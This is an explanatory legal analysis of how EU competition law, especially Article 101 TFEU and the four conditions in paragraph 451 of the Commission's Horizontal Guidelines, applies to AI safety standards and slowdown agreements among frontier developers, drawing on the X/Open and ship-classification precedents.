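# EU competition law conditions for AI safety standards written by industry

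## What does EU competition law ask of rivals who write a standard together?

A technical standard is a written set of requirements that a product, service or method may meet. The 4G and 5G specifications, for example, let phones of competing brands use the same networks. Competing companies write many such standards together, and EU competition law (called antitrust law in the US) treats the result as an agreement between rivals, which may be unlawful. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. If they agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, or on when to hold back a release, their agreement is subject to the same rules as one between makers of phones or heating pipes.

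The main official guide to that examination is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty*, usually called the Horizontal Guidelines because they deal with cooperation between companies at the same level of a market. The Commission, the EU's executive and chief competition enforcer, published them in the Official Journal on 21 July 2023 (European Sources Online). Paragraph 451 lists four conditions under which a standard written by competitors will generally be lawful. How far companies can rely on these conditions depends on Article 101 itself.

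### Article 101

Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* has three paragraphs: a prohibition, a penalty of nullity and an exception.

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings and "concerted practices" if they may affect trade between Member States and have the object or effect of restricting competition within the EU's internal market. An undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status and however it is financed, so a non-profit laboratory that sells access to its models counts as one. The Treaty's examples of prohibited conduct include agreements that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement about how to develop AI could easily involve such limits or controls.

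Article 101(2) makes prohibited agreements automatically void. Article 101(3) makes an exception for agreements whose benefits meet four tests, and companies that rely on it must prove that their agreement meets them. Under Regulation 1/2003, the EU's procedural law for competition cases (EUR-Lex, 2009), the prohibition and the exception both apply without an advance ruling, so an agreement that restricts competition and does not qualify for the exception is illegal from the start. Companies therefore have to assess their own agreements and bear the risk of being wrong.

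The prohibition can apply to rivals even if they sign nothing. The Commission describes an agreement as any "concurrence of wills" to cooperate, and *Article 101 TFEU*, a textbook overview from Oxford University Press, includes gentleman's agreements. The prohibition also covers concerted practices, in which companies reach no agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competing with practical cooperation.

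The list includes decisions by associations because competitors could otherwise do through a trade body what they may not do by contract. An association, for this purpose, is a body through which companies of the same general type coordinate their conduct on the market. A rule adopted by its board counts as a decision even though no member has contracted with any other. A non-binding recommendation also counts if members normally comply with it, according to Oxford University Press, which cites the Court of Justice's *IAZ* judgment. An industry body therefore gains little protection by calling its AI safety guidance "best practice".

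Government approval does little to protect companies from Article 101 either. The article does not apply where national law requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete, but it applies in full where a government only encourages companies to regulate themselves.

### Restrictions by object and by effect

A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that an authority need not prove its effects. Price-fixing is the classic case. To decide whether an agreement falls into this category, an authority looks at its content, its objectives and its economic and legal context. The Court of Justice insists that the category be interpreted strictly. Bad intent is not necessary, though it can count as evidence. The Commission notes that it may treat a type of agreement as a restriction by object even if it has never done so before.

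A restriction by effect is harder to prove. The authority must compare the actual market with the market as it would have been without the agreement. It must then show that the agreement has, or is likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on price, output, quality, variety or innovation.

The parties' market share matters when assessing an agreement's effects on competition, but hardly at all when the agreement restricts competition by object. The Commission considers that competitors with a combined market share of 10% or less do not appreciably restrict competition, unless the restriction is by object. Above 10% there is no presumption in either direction. If most frontier developers backed a standard, their combined share would probably exceed 10%.

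The Guidelines describe two kinds of standardisation agreement that restrict competition by object. In the first, the standard is part of a wider plan to exclude competitors (paragraph 446). For example, a national association of manufacturers might set a standard and then put pressure on outsiders not to sell products that do not meet it. The Commission also cites its own *Pre-insulated pipes* decision, where part of the infringement was the use of norms and standards to keep out or delay a new technology that would have lowered prices. In the second, companies use talks about patent licensing terms as a cover for fixing prices (paragraph 447).

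A published, voluntary safety standard does not resemble these cases, and its legality would ordinarily depend on its effects. It would resemble them more if its drafters then pressed cloud providers to stop serving every developer that did not comply.

### The harms the Commission looks for

The Commission writes that standards generally produce significant economic benefits because they open up markets, lower costs and can maintain or improve quality and safety. Its concerns, set out in paragraphs 442 to 444, are about what competitors may do while writing a standard together.

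One worry is collusion. People from rival companies who meet to draft a standard can also exchange commercially sensitive information, which may weaken price competition or help the companies limit output. For example, an AI developer that tells its competitors when it will need a new safety test ready may also reveal when it plans to release its next model.

A standard can also foreclose rival technology. Technical solutions compete for a place in a standard while it is being drafted. Once the drafters have chosen, the losing solutions and the companies behind them may face a barrier to entry. The danger is greater if the standard prescribes one technology exclusively, if members must use that standard and no other, or if the drafters have excluded some companies without good reason. For example, a safety standard that required one method of monitoring a model could hold back a developer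 with a different and possibly better method.

The remaining harm is denial of access. A company may be unable to get access to the finished specification or the patents needed to apply it, or may get it only on prohibitive or discriminatory terms. That company will struggle to compete where customers expect compliance. The owner of an essential patent can also exploit its position after the industry has committed to the standard by refusing licences or charging excessive royalties, a practice competition lawyers call hold-up.

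### The four conditions

The Commission's answer to these risks is paragraph 451. A standardisation agreement will generally not restrict competition if it meets all of the following, in the paragraph's own words:

1. "participation in standard development is unrestricted": every competitor in the markets that the standard affects can take part in the process that leads to its selection;
2. "the procedure for adopting the standard in question is transparent": stakeholders can find out about planned, current and finished work in good time at each stage;
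3. there is "no obligation to comply with the standard": members remain free to sell products that depart from it and to develop alternatives;
4. the agreement provides "effective access to the standard on FRAND terms": anyone can obtain the specification, and licences to any essential patents, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which may mean free of charge.

Paragraphs 452 to 457 give the details, which are mostly requirements for the rules of the standards developer (the body that writes the standard). For instance, it should have objective and non-discriminatory procedures for allocating votes.

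The conditions matter only for agreements that could create market power. The Commission states in paragraph 448 that a standardisation agreement cannot produce restrictive effects without market power, and that such effects are very unlikely where several voluntary standards compete effectively. Two or three rival AI safety standards, each with real support, would therefore raise far less concern than a single standard adopted by every large developer.

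Open participation, transparency and freedom to depart from the standard all work against foreclosure, and the access condition deals with denial of access, but none of these conditions controls what competitors tell each other in meetings. The Commission covers that in a separate chapter on information exchange. A group of developers could therefore satisfy paragraph 451 in full and still break Article 101 because its members had used the drafting sessions to compare prices.

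### How much protection they give

Lawyers commonly call paragraph 451 a safe harbour, but the European Commission does not use the term there. The Commission's *Explanatory note on the main changes proposed*, which describes the 2023 reform, uses "safe harbour" for the block exemptions, which are binding regulations that exempt whole categories of agreement, here on research and development and on specialisation in production. The note also uses "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards, but it applies neither term to ordinary standards.

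Agreements that meet the conditions will "generally" not restrict competition, but this is not guaranteed. The Commission warns at the start of the Guidelines that they are not a "checklist" that companies can apply mechanically.

Under paragraph 450, an agreement that misses one or even all four of the conditions is not presumed to restrict competition. The companies must then assess their particular agreement to determine whether it falls under Article 101(1) and, if it does, whether Article 101(3) exempts it. The Commission adds that standards developers may adopt quite different rules as long as those rules comply with competition law, and that it considers competition between different ways of writing standards healthy.

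The Guidelines do bind the Commission itself to some extent. Smulders (2009) quotes the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dansk Rørindustri*, a case about the Commission's guidelines on fines. The Court held that an institution that publishes rules of conduct "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion". If it departs from those rules, it may breach the principles of equal treatment and legitimate expectations. A consortium that was fined despite meeting all four conditions would have a strong argument in court, although the Commission could point to the word "generally" in reply.

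In the leading case, *Expedia*, decided on 13 December 2012, the Court of Justice held that the Commission's notice on minor agreements binds only the Commission, not national authorities or courts, as a case note on JD Supra explains. The French competition authority had condemned an agreement between the railway company SNCF and the travel company Expedia to create an online agency for train tickets. Expedia objected that the partners' market shares fell below the notice's threshold. Under the ruling, a national authority may act below that threshold if the restriction is appreciable.

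According to Competition Policy International, one of the Court's reasons was that the notice had appeared in the "C" series of the Official Journal, which carries information and recommendations, rather than the "L" series, which carries binding measures. The Horizontal Guidelines are also in the C series, so the same reasoning very probably applies to them. The Commission also accepts in the Guidelines that the Court of Justice may interpret Article 101 differently. A developer harmed by a standard could therefore sue in a national court, which could find an infringement even if the drafters had fully complied with paragraph 451.

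### What changed in 2023

According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the same conditions appeared in nearly the same words in paragraph 280 of the 2011 guidelines, and the Commission's general approach has not changed. One small difference is that the 2011 guidelines referred to "access" to the standard, while the current ones refer to "effective access".

The main change concerns open participation. Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), another law firm, sees greater flexibility to restrict it. In paragraph 470 the Commission now accepts that a restricted drafting group may do no harm in certain situations. It gives three examples:

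- several standards and standards developers compete with one another;
- the group could not have adopted the standard without the restriction, or would have been unlikely to;
- the restriction is temporary and meant to speed up the work, and all competitors can become involved at major milestones.

Paragraph 470 is in the part of the Guidelines on agreements that do not meet the four conditions. A small group of frontier developers that relies on it therefore cannot rely on paragraph 451 and has to defend its agreement on the facts. Paragraph 470 only improves the group's chances in that individual assessment.

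The other amendments deal with patents. Participants should now identify relevant patents by number where they can, instead of declaring in general terms that they probably hold some. Patent holders may also announce a maximum total royalty before the standard is adopted, which in principle does not restrict competition. These changes make little difference to safety practices that involve no patented technology.

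### Companies outside the EU, and the price of a breach

Many frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, but Article 101 can still apply to them. It covers agreements that may affect trade between Member States and restrict competition inside the internal market, and the Treaty text contains no test of where the parties are based or where they met. PastPaperHero's *Art. 101 TFEU*, a study guide for law students, draws the usual conclusion that the rule can catch arrangements made outside the EU if they produce effects within it. The judgments that the Commission cites on liability under Article 101 include cases brought by the American chemical company du Pont and the South Korean manufacturer LG Electronics.

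A safety standard drafted in San Francisco can fall under Article 101 if it shapes what its drafters sell in France and Germany. The Commission presumes that an agreement between competitors has no appreciable effect on trade between Member States only if the parties' combined share of any affected EU market is at most 5% and their combined annual EU turnover in the products concerned is at most €40 million. Large AI developers acting together are unlikely to qualify. A foreign parent company also cannot avoid responsibility by acting through a European subsidiary that it controls, since the law treats the two as a single undertaking.

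The most visible sanction is a fine. The European Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine may not exceed 10% of the undertaking's total turnover, meaning its worldwide sales of all products and services, in the business year before the decision. A company with €30 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to €3 billion, however little of that revenue came from Europe. *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* (Gentile, Reims and Petrov, 2021) points out that negligence is enough for a fine. The Commission can also fine associations, so a consortium may be liable in its own right. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on review.

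The Commission uses these powers regularly. Between May 2004 and August 2024 it adopted 225 enforcement decisions and imposed fines of more than €42 billion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). The decisions cover abuse of a dominant position as well as agreements, and some closed cases by accepting commitments from the companies.

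Nullity may do more harm to a safety standard than a fine. If an agreement is unlawful, the parts that restrict competition are void. So if developers have bound one another to a safety measure, and that obligation is what restricts competition, none of them can enforce it in court against a member that abandons the measure.

Those harmed by an infringement can also sue for damages. The Court of Justice recognises their right to compensation, but consumers have rarely obtained it, as the trade news site PYMNTS noted in a report on a Commission proposal to make such claims easier.

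The procedures for enforcing EU competition law may change. According to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*, a public consultation on reforming the regulation ran from July to October 2025. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states to follow in 2027 at the earliest. The reform concerns powers of investigation and fining. It cannot amend Article 101, which is part of the Treaty.

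## Which AI safety practices count as standardisation agreements?

The four conditions in paragraph 451 of the European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines apply only to standardisation agreements, but AI developers use the word "standard" for many other things. Paragraph 436 defines standardisation agreements as those whose primary objective is to define technical or quality requirements that current or future products, production processes, services or methods may meet.

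The definition is wide in most respects. It covers voluntary requirements, since products only "may" comply with them. The Commission's examples include standards adopted by recognised bodies, specifications written by consortia, and agreements between independent companies, so a standards body need not be involved. Two developers that agree by email on a common test for bioweapons risk could therefore have made a standardisation agreement. The terms for obtaining a quality mark or a regulator's approval can also count as a standard.

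The words "primary objective" limit the definition. An agreement between competitors on what information to share or how fast to build AI systems does not become a standardisation agreement just because its purpose is safety.

| Practice | Standardisation agreement? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company's own safety framework | No | The company has agreed with nobody |
| Similar frameworks adopted in parallel | Not on similarity alone | Companies may reach the same answer separately |
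| Commitments to a government | Usually not | Each company makes its promise to the government |
| An industry body's descriptive reports | No | They record what companies do and set no requirement |
| An industry body's recommended practices | Yes, if members normally follow them | They define requirements for models or testing |
| A shared benchmark | Only once rivals agree to use it | Until then it is a research tool |
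| A content provenance specification | Yes | It defines a common technical format |
| One company's proposal for common measurements and incident reporting | Not yet | It needs rivals to adopt it |

### Company frameworks and promises to governments

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts risks into tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. It also covers security, incident response and reporting on models. These are technical requirements, but OpenAI imposes them only on itself. Article 101 does not apply to a decision that a company makes alone, even if its rivals study the result closely.

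Similarities between developers' published frameworks are not enough to show an agreement. In its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Developers can point to regulation as another explanation. OpenAI wrote its framework around specific regulatory obligations, and rivals with the same obligations will tend to write similar documents.

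However, the developers have discussed the subject together, which weakens that defence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) credits the Forum, a joint body of leading US developers, with a key role in pioneering these frameworks. The Forum published a brief on the frameworks' components in November 2024. If companies' frameworks match because they all followed that brief, an authority would probably treat the brief as the standard and the frameworks as evidence that members comply with it.

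Promises to governments usually fall outside the definition for a similar reason. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's answers to questions about how it identifies and evaluates risks. Each reporting company describes its own practices to an international body, and no rival is a party to the answers.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, are a less clear-cut case because the companies all endorsed one text. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, which are the most important requirement, so the text is a weak candidate for a standard. It would be a stronger one if the signatories had agreed on common thresholds.

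The Guidelines do not cover technical standards that a body prepares in the exercise of public powers (paragraph 437).

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as a non-profit for work on the safety and security of frontier AI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Membership* page lists these six companies, and each had one seat on the board at the end of 2025. In November 2026 the Forum's home page named only the four founders, but its published news includes no announcement that Amazon or Meta has left. To join, a company must show, among other things, that it has the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

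The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. It focuses on severe risks such as CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its mandate is to identify best practices and "support" the development of standards, so it does not present itself as a standards developer. It also comments on other bodies' drafts, including a testing and evaluation standard from the US standards agency NIST.

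The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. The latest technical report, from February 2026, covers managing advanced cyber risks. Briefs from 2026 cover the security of AI agents, incident reporting, and the risks of combining agents with biological tools.

Much of this output is descriptive. The Forum calls its report on capability assessments, which test for dangerous abilities, "a snapshot of current practices". A developer can learn from it what others do and decide for itself whether to do the same.

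Some of the briefs go further. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from May 2025, identifies an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards. Such a threshold is close to a quality requirement for future products. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, covers which test results companies should publish, share only with trusted experts or keep private. If members normally follow either brief, it could count as a decision by an association.

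The Frontier Model Forum's members have also signed an agreement under which, since March 2025, they have shared information about vulnerabilities, threats and what the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page calls "capabilities of concern". Because the agreement's main purpose is to exchange information, it falls under the Commission's chapter on information exchange and is not a standardisation agreement. Sharing information about capabilities of concern is the most delicate for competition, because a company that warns its rivals about a dangerous new ability in an unreleased model may also be telling them how strong that model is.

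### Benchmarks, provenance marks and incident reports

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The research group SecureBio built one, the Virology Capabilities Test, with a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. The Forum's four founding members and several philanthropists pay for the fund, which the Forum now manages. Jointly funding research does not set a standard, and any developer can ignore the test or choose a different one. But if developers agree to use the test to decide when a model needs extra safeguards, they define a requirement for a method, and their agreement fits paragraph 436.

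Content provenance specifications fit the definition most easily. They set out how to attach a verifiable record of origin to an image, video or sound file, so that one company's software can read a record written by another's. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, writes the best-known specification. Not all its members compete with each other, which lowers the risk because the Commission expects restrictive effects only in specific circumstances where competitors are involved (paragraph 441).

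OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from 21 September 2026, calls on the United States to lead an international effort on standards for frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that they could cover:

- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take on more of the work of building their successors, and how much autonomous research happens inside a company;
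- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common severity levels.

An OpenAI official told Axios that the incident standards should cover events in test settings as well as in the real world (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

The standards in OpenAI's publication are requirements for methods and processes, so an agreement among developers to adopt them would be a standardisation agreement. The publication alone is only a proposal. OpenAI stresses that the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, but the definition of a standardisation agreement includes voluntary standards.

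Whether AI safety standards count as standardisation agreements depends largely on who writes them. A government agency might be exercising public powers when it drafts a standard, but an industry body ordinarily would not be. OpenAI wants standards work to run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, and through national industry bodies. In a separate pledge, it promised to build a voluntary effort with other frontier labs "with or without government support". Without government support, the exclusion in paragraph 437 for the exercise of public powers would be very unlikely to apply.

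A common scale for the severity of incidents is a standard, but the reports companies then send each other are an exchange of information. Figures on how much research a company has automated would be particularly useful to its rivals. Developers would run less legal risk by sending such figures to a public agency than by sharing them with each other.

### The market power filter

A practice that fits the definition may still not harm competition, because a standard has no restrictive effects without market power (paragraph 448). Market power is the ability to profitably keep prices above the competitive level, or output, quality or innovation below it, for some time.

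Competition between standards limits the power of any one standards developer to exclude methods. Suppose customers accept models tested under any of three competing safety standards. An AI developer whose monitoring method does not satisfy one standard can use another, and standards developers that reject good methods will lose support.

A standard's influence depends on how many companies use it. That number may be unknown during drafting, so the market shares of the companies involved may have to serve as a rough guide. A Forum brief that members ignore gives nobody market power. If all six members applied the same biosafety threshold, they probably could not rely on the market-power filter, even though SpaceXAI and the Chinese and European developers are not members.

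This filter is in some tension with the aims of a safety standard. If a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, the useful standard is one that every developer follows. OpenAI has proposed global standards. The closer the industry comes to that goal, the less competition between standards remains, and the more developers will need to meet the four conditions.

### The four markets

An authority has to identify the market in which a standard might do harm. Paragraph 438 lists four possibilities, and each has a counterpart in AI:

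1. *The products or services to which the standard relates.* For frontier AI these are general-purpose models, which developers sell as subscriptions or through programming interfaces.
2. *Technology*, where the drafters develop or select a technology, or where companies market intellectual property separately from products. AI examples include watermarking methods, monitoring tools and filters that block dangerous requests.
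3. *The development of standards*, where several bodies or agreements exist. Organisations active here include formal standards bodies and the Appia Foundation, which aims to make safety practices interoperable across organisations, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body of their own by early 2027, as reported in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.
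4. *Testing and certification*, where relevant. The counterpart is the work of outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities or check a developer's safeguards.

Testing and certification could suffer even if developers competed as strongly as before. There are few frontier developers, so an evaluator has few potential customers. If developers agreed to recognise only one benchmark or one list of approved assessors, other evaluators could lose most of their market. The Forum published a technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025, and its members help pay for new benchmarks. The same companies may therefore fund the tests, buy them and decide which ones to recognise.

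### Safety requirements and agreements to slow down

OpenAI has suggested that frontier labs agree on "certain standards around AI control evaluations" and on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". The first fits the definition of a standard, but the second may not if the mechanism is a promise to build more slowly.

Many safety requirements delay development as a side effect. Testing a model for hacking skills takes time, and a bad result may postpone its release. But any developer that meets the requirement can proceed at its own pace, and one that finds a quicker way to make its model safe gains an advantage. An agreement to slow down limits the pace directly, so it delays safe models as well as dangerous ones.

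An agreement whose primary objective is to limit output or technical development falls outside paragraph 436, so the four conditions offer it no protection. Opening the talks to every developer could make matters worse, because fewer competitors would remain outside the agreement to put competitive pressure on its members. The rest of the chapter does not help either, since the Commission treats limits on production, innovation and technical development in paragraph 441 as harms that a standard may cause.

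The market power filter may also be unavailable, because an agreement to limit output can be a restriction by object. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Irish beef processors planned to cut capacity by about a quarter to deal with chronic overcapacity. The Court of Justice held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, even though the processors wanted to rescue their industry. Developers who agreed to slow down for safety would face the same argument and probably have to defend the agreement under Article 101(3).

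A pending US lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement of this kind. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The plaintiffs argue that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed. The plaintiffs say that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. They do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an antitrust exemption.

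Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* also describes the alleged agreement as public. The defendants may reply that they only endorsed a policy. Altman's response, for instance, welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements", which sounds more like a standard than an agreement to slow down. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the case was still at the complaint stage as of 3 October 2026 and the court had not certified a class.

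The court will apply US antitrust law, and its ruling will not bind anyone applying Article 101. But similar facts could create legal risk in Europe, where public statements can also form part of a concerted practice. In its chapter on information exchange, the Commission notes that a company may be liable if it requested or accepted a rival's commercially sensitive disclosure. Authorities can presume that the company takes the information into account unless it publicly distances itself or reports the disclosure. Executives who publicly welcome a rival's plan to slow down are not distancing their company from it. Liability would depend largely on whether the statements revealed actual development plans, since a general appeal for caution might contain nothing commercially sensitive.

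OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 lies between a safety requirement and a slowdown. The company called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. These limits would change as confidence in safety improves, and developers would have to show that adequate safeguards are in place before passing each threshold. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, the company has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass.

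Those details could decide how EU law classifies the agreement. The threshold would look like a safety requirement if there were a published test that any developer could pass by its own efforts. It would operate as a cap on development if no such test existed, or if a developer with good evidence still needed its rivals' consent to continue.

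## Must every competitor be allowed to take part?

The first condition in paragraph 451 is unrestricted participation. In a footnote to paragraph 452, the European Commission extends it to every step in choosing a standard, including preparatory work in special interest groups. The founders of an AI standards body therefore cannot settle the main points in private and then invite everyone else to a final vote.

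The competitors who must be admitted can include companies that don't build large models. A safety standard may also affect the markets for technology and testing, so a company that sells monitoring software or tests models for dangerous abilities may have as good a claim to take part as a rival developer.

Voting procedures must be objective and non-discriminatory, but they need not give each company one vote. In formal standards bodies, national delegations often vote instead. If an AI consortium weighted votes by revenue or computing power, however, the largest developers would control the outcome, and a small rival could argue that the formula discriminated against it. Drafters who have to choose between technologies should also have objective criteria for doing so.

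The Commission considers a restrictive effect likely if a group keeps some companies from influencing the standard, except in the situations in paragraph 470 (paragraph 467). Equal access matters more when the standard is likely to have a greater impact on the market and has a wider range of possible uses (paragraph 469). A standard on when developers may release general-purpose models would be likely to have a large market impact and would have a wide range of possible uses.

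The Guidelines cite two cases in which the Commission examined a standards group with selective membership. One concerned computers and the other ships.

### X/Open Group

In the mid-1980s, a program written for one make of computer usually did not run on another, so customers with a lot of software were tied to their supplier. Unix, an operating system from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, could run on many kinds of hardware. But it had 30 to 35 commercial versions, and a program written for one needed changes to run on another.

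Six European manufacturers (Bull, ICL, Nixdorf, Olivetti, Philips and Siemens) agreed in June 1985 to select a common set of software interfaces. Ericsson, Digital and Sperry joined later. *X/Open Group* (1987), in the French patent law journal Dossiers Brevets, reprints the Commission's decision on the agreement.

Much about the group was harmless to competition. Members did not have to build their products to the standard, which the group published in a guide that anyone could buy. They exchanged technical information but not prices, customer details or production plans, and the Commission found nothing wrong with this exchange.

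The difficulty was how the group admitted members. It would consider "in particular" large manufacturers with experience of Unix, which the members took to mean companies with more than $500 million in annual information technology revenue. A candidate also needed the votes of a majority of members, so the majority could reject a company that met the criteria and admit one that did not but had special qualifications.

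On 15 December 1986 the Commission decided that these admission rules restricted competition under Article 85, the predecessor of Article 101. Non-members could not influence the choice of interfaces or acquire the know-how that came with the work. Members also knew the final definitions before publication, so they could start building earlier. The Commission distinguished this from the lead that companies hope to gain from joint research. Rivals of a research group can develop a competing product, but a company that wants to apply a standard depends on the people who define and publish it.

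No excluded competitor had complained. The only outside comment came from a German lawyers' institute, which supported the agreement because its members wanted software that would run on different machines.

The Commission then exempted the agreement. It found that the benefits, more software and more freedom to combine equipment from different suppliers, easily outweighed the harm. The group could not have functioned if every willing company had a right to join, because it is hard to assemble people with authority to commit their companies, and each new member makes it harder. Only large manufacturers could normally be expected to supply the necessary resources. The Commission said that an essential element in its decision was the group's willingness to release its results as quickly as possible.

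The European Commission's *Decisions Art. 81/82 (ex 85/86)* (2000) records that X/Open received an exemption with conditions and obligations. The exemption ran until 30 November 1990, and each year X/Open had to report every application it had refused, since it might apply even necessary criteria unreasonably. X/Open later brought more outsiders into its work. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, describes a meeting at which non-member manufacturers, such as Cray Research and Amdahl, and more than 100 users could propose features for future specifications. X/Open limited its own members to one representative each.

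The first half of the decision is more troubling for frontier developers. Publishing a finished safety standard, even free of charge, does not make up for excluding competitors from the drafting. If a club decides in January that models with a certain level of skill in biology need a new kind of screening, and publishes the requirement in June, its members have had five months to build the screening. An outsider planning a July release has a few weeks, and must either postpone the release or sell a model that fails the standard.

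The exemption offers a club today only limited reassurance, because the Commission could supervise X/Open through its annual reports, whereas a club now has to assess its own agreement. The Commission has also since taken a stricter position. Under paragraph 481, participation should generally be open unless that would cause significant inefficiencies, such as long delays, and a group that restricts participation should remove or reduce the resulting harm.

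### Ship Classification

Classification societies write technical rules for the design and construction of ships and inspect ships against them. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) adopts minimum requirements that its members must build into their own rules (IACS, 2025), although a member may set stricter ones. This case is a closer parallel to AI than X/Open because the standards concern safety and people can die if a classification society is careless.

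In a preliminary assessment of 12 May 2009, the Commission objected to how IACS handled membership. It was also concerned that IACS might have kept non-members out of its technical working groups and away from background documents. According to European Sources Online, the Commission thought such conduct would have made it harder for other classification societies to enter the market and grow.

IACS disagreed but offered commitments, which it proposed should last five years (European Commission, 2009). Interested parties had a month to comment on them (MLex, 2009), and the Commission made them binding on 14 October 2009.

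The text of the commitments, IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, contains ten criteria for membership. A society must, for example, be able to maintain its own rules for the whole classification process, have experience of assessing ship designs, employ enough technical staff for the size of its fleet, and be independent of shipowners and shipbuilders. These are demanding tests, and IACS kept the right to refuse societies that failed them. What it gave up was much of its discretion:

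- It had to give written reasons for every decision to admit, suspend or exclude a society, and an independent board of technical and legal experts would hear appeals.
- It had to check existing members against the same criteria at intervals, and suspend or remove those that failed.
- Outside auditors, instead of IACS itself, would check compliance with its quality scheme after a transition period, and non-members could ask for the same audit.
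- An applicant that met every criterion except a record of contributing to IACS's work would join without a vote. It would gain one automatically if it contributed satisfactorily over its first three years.

Societies that did not or could not join IACS also gained a role in drafting its resolutions. An online forum would show them every technical project leading to a new resolution, with the first draft as soon as it was available. They could comment and upload proposals there. A registered non-member would have a month after a new project appeared on the forum to ask to join the working group, where it would have the same information and opportunity to speak as members. It could appeal if the group excluded it. IACS also promised to publish its resolutions at the same time as it gave them to members, who would no longer see the finished text first.

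A company could use the forum only if it was a genuine classification society, with its own rules and authorisation from a state that registers ships. Only members could put a working group's recommendation forward for adoption, although the chair had to summarise everyone's views.

Neelie Kroes, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the decision "opens up the ship classification market", according to Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS pledges on ship classification*. In Lloyd's List's *IACS strikes deal with Brussels, says Salerno*, an IACS member said instead that the association would keep its exclusive membership in return for letting non-members help draw up common rules. Both descriptions fit the text, because IACS opened its drafting much further than its membership.

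The criteria seem to have lasted beyond the five-year term. IACS's *Charter and Annexes* (2025) still requires members to show that they can develop and maintain their own classification rules. More than 50 classification societies were outside the association in 2024. That number alone does not show that the criteria are too strict, since some of those societies may lack the necessary staff or not want to join.

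The case is a weaker precedent than X/Open because the Commission accepted the commitments without finding an infringement, as INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, told its members. But the Guidelines quote with approval the Commission's reasoning that the new criteria kept out societies whose lack of competence would have impaired the work, and did not hinder those that were technically competent and willing to join.

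A club of frontier developers could follow this model by requiring competence and reserving the final vote for members, provided it published its criteria, gave reasons for refusals and let competent outsiders take part in drafting. The arrangement would still need an individual assessment, since the Commission cites the case when discussing restricted participation and Article 101(3).

### The Frontier Model Forum's criteria

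The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria are frontier capability, a record of safety and a willingness to contribute. Paragraph 452 is about access to the drafting of a standard, so these criteria matter for competition law only if the Forum writes a standard and limits the drafting to members. It could avoid the problem by opening the drafting group for that standard to non-members, as IACS did.

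If the Forum let only members draft standards, its requirement that they show frontier capability "at scale" would fail paragraph 452. Companies with smaller models compete with the Forum's members for many of the same customers, and a biosafety threshold or testing requirement could affect them too. The criterion is also vaguer than X/Open's, because a company could check whether its revenue exceeded $500 million, but the Forum's membership page gives no figure for "at scale".

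The same criterion excludes companies that develop safety technology but no models. According to paragraph 473, a body that excludes businesses active only in technology may lose better technologies. It can also lose expertise. For example, SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test, would not qualify for membership.

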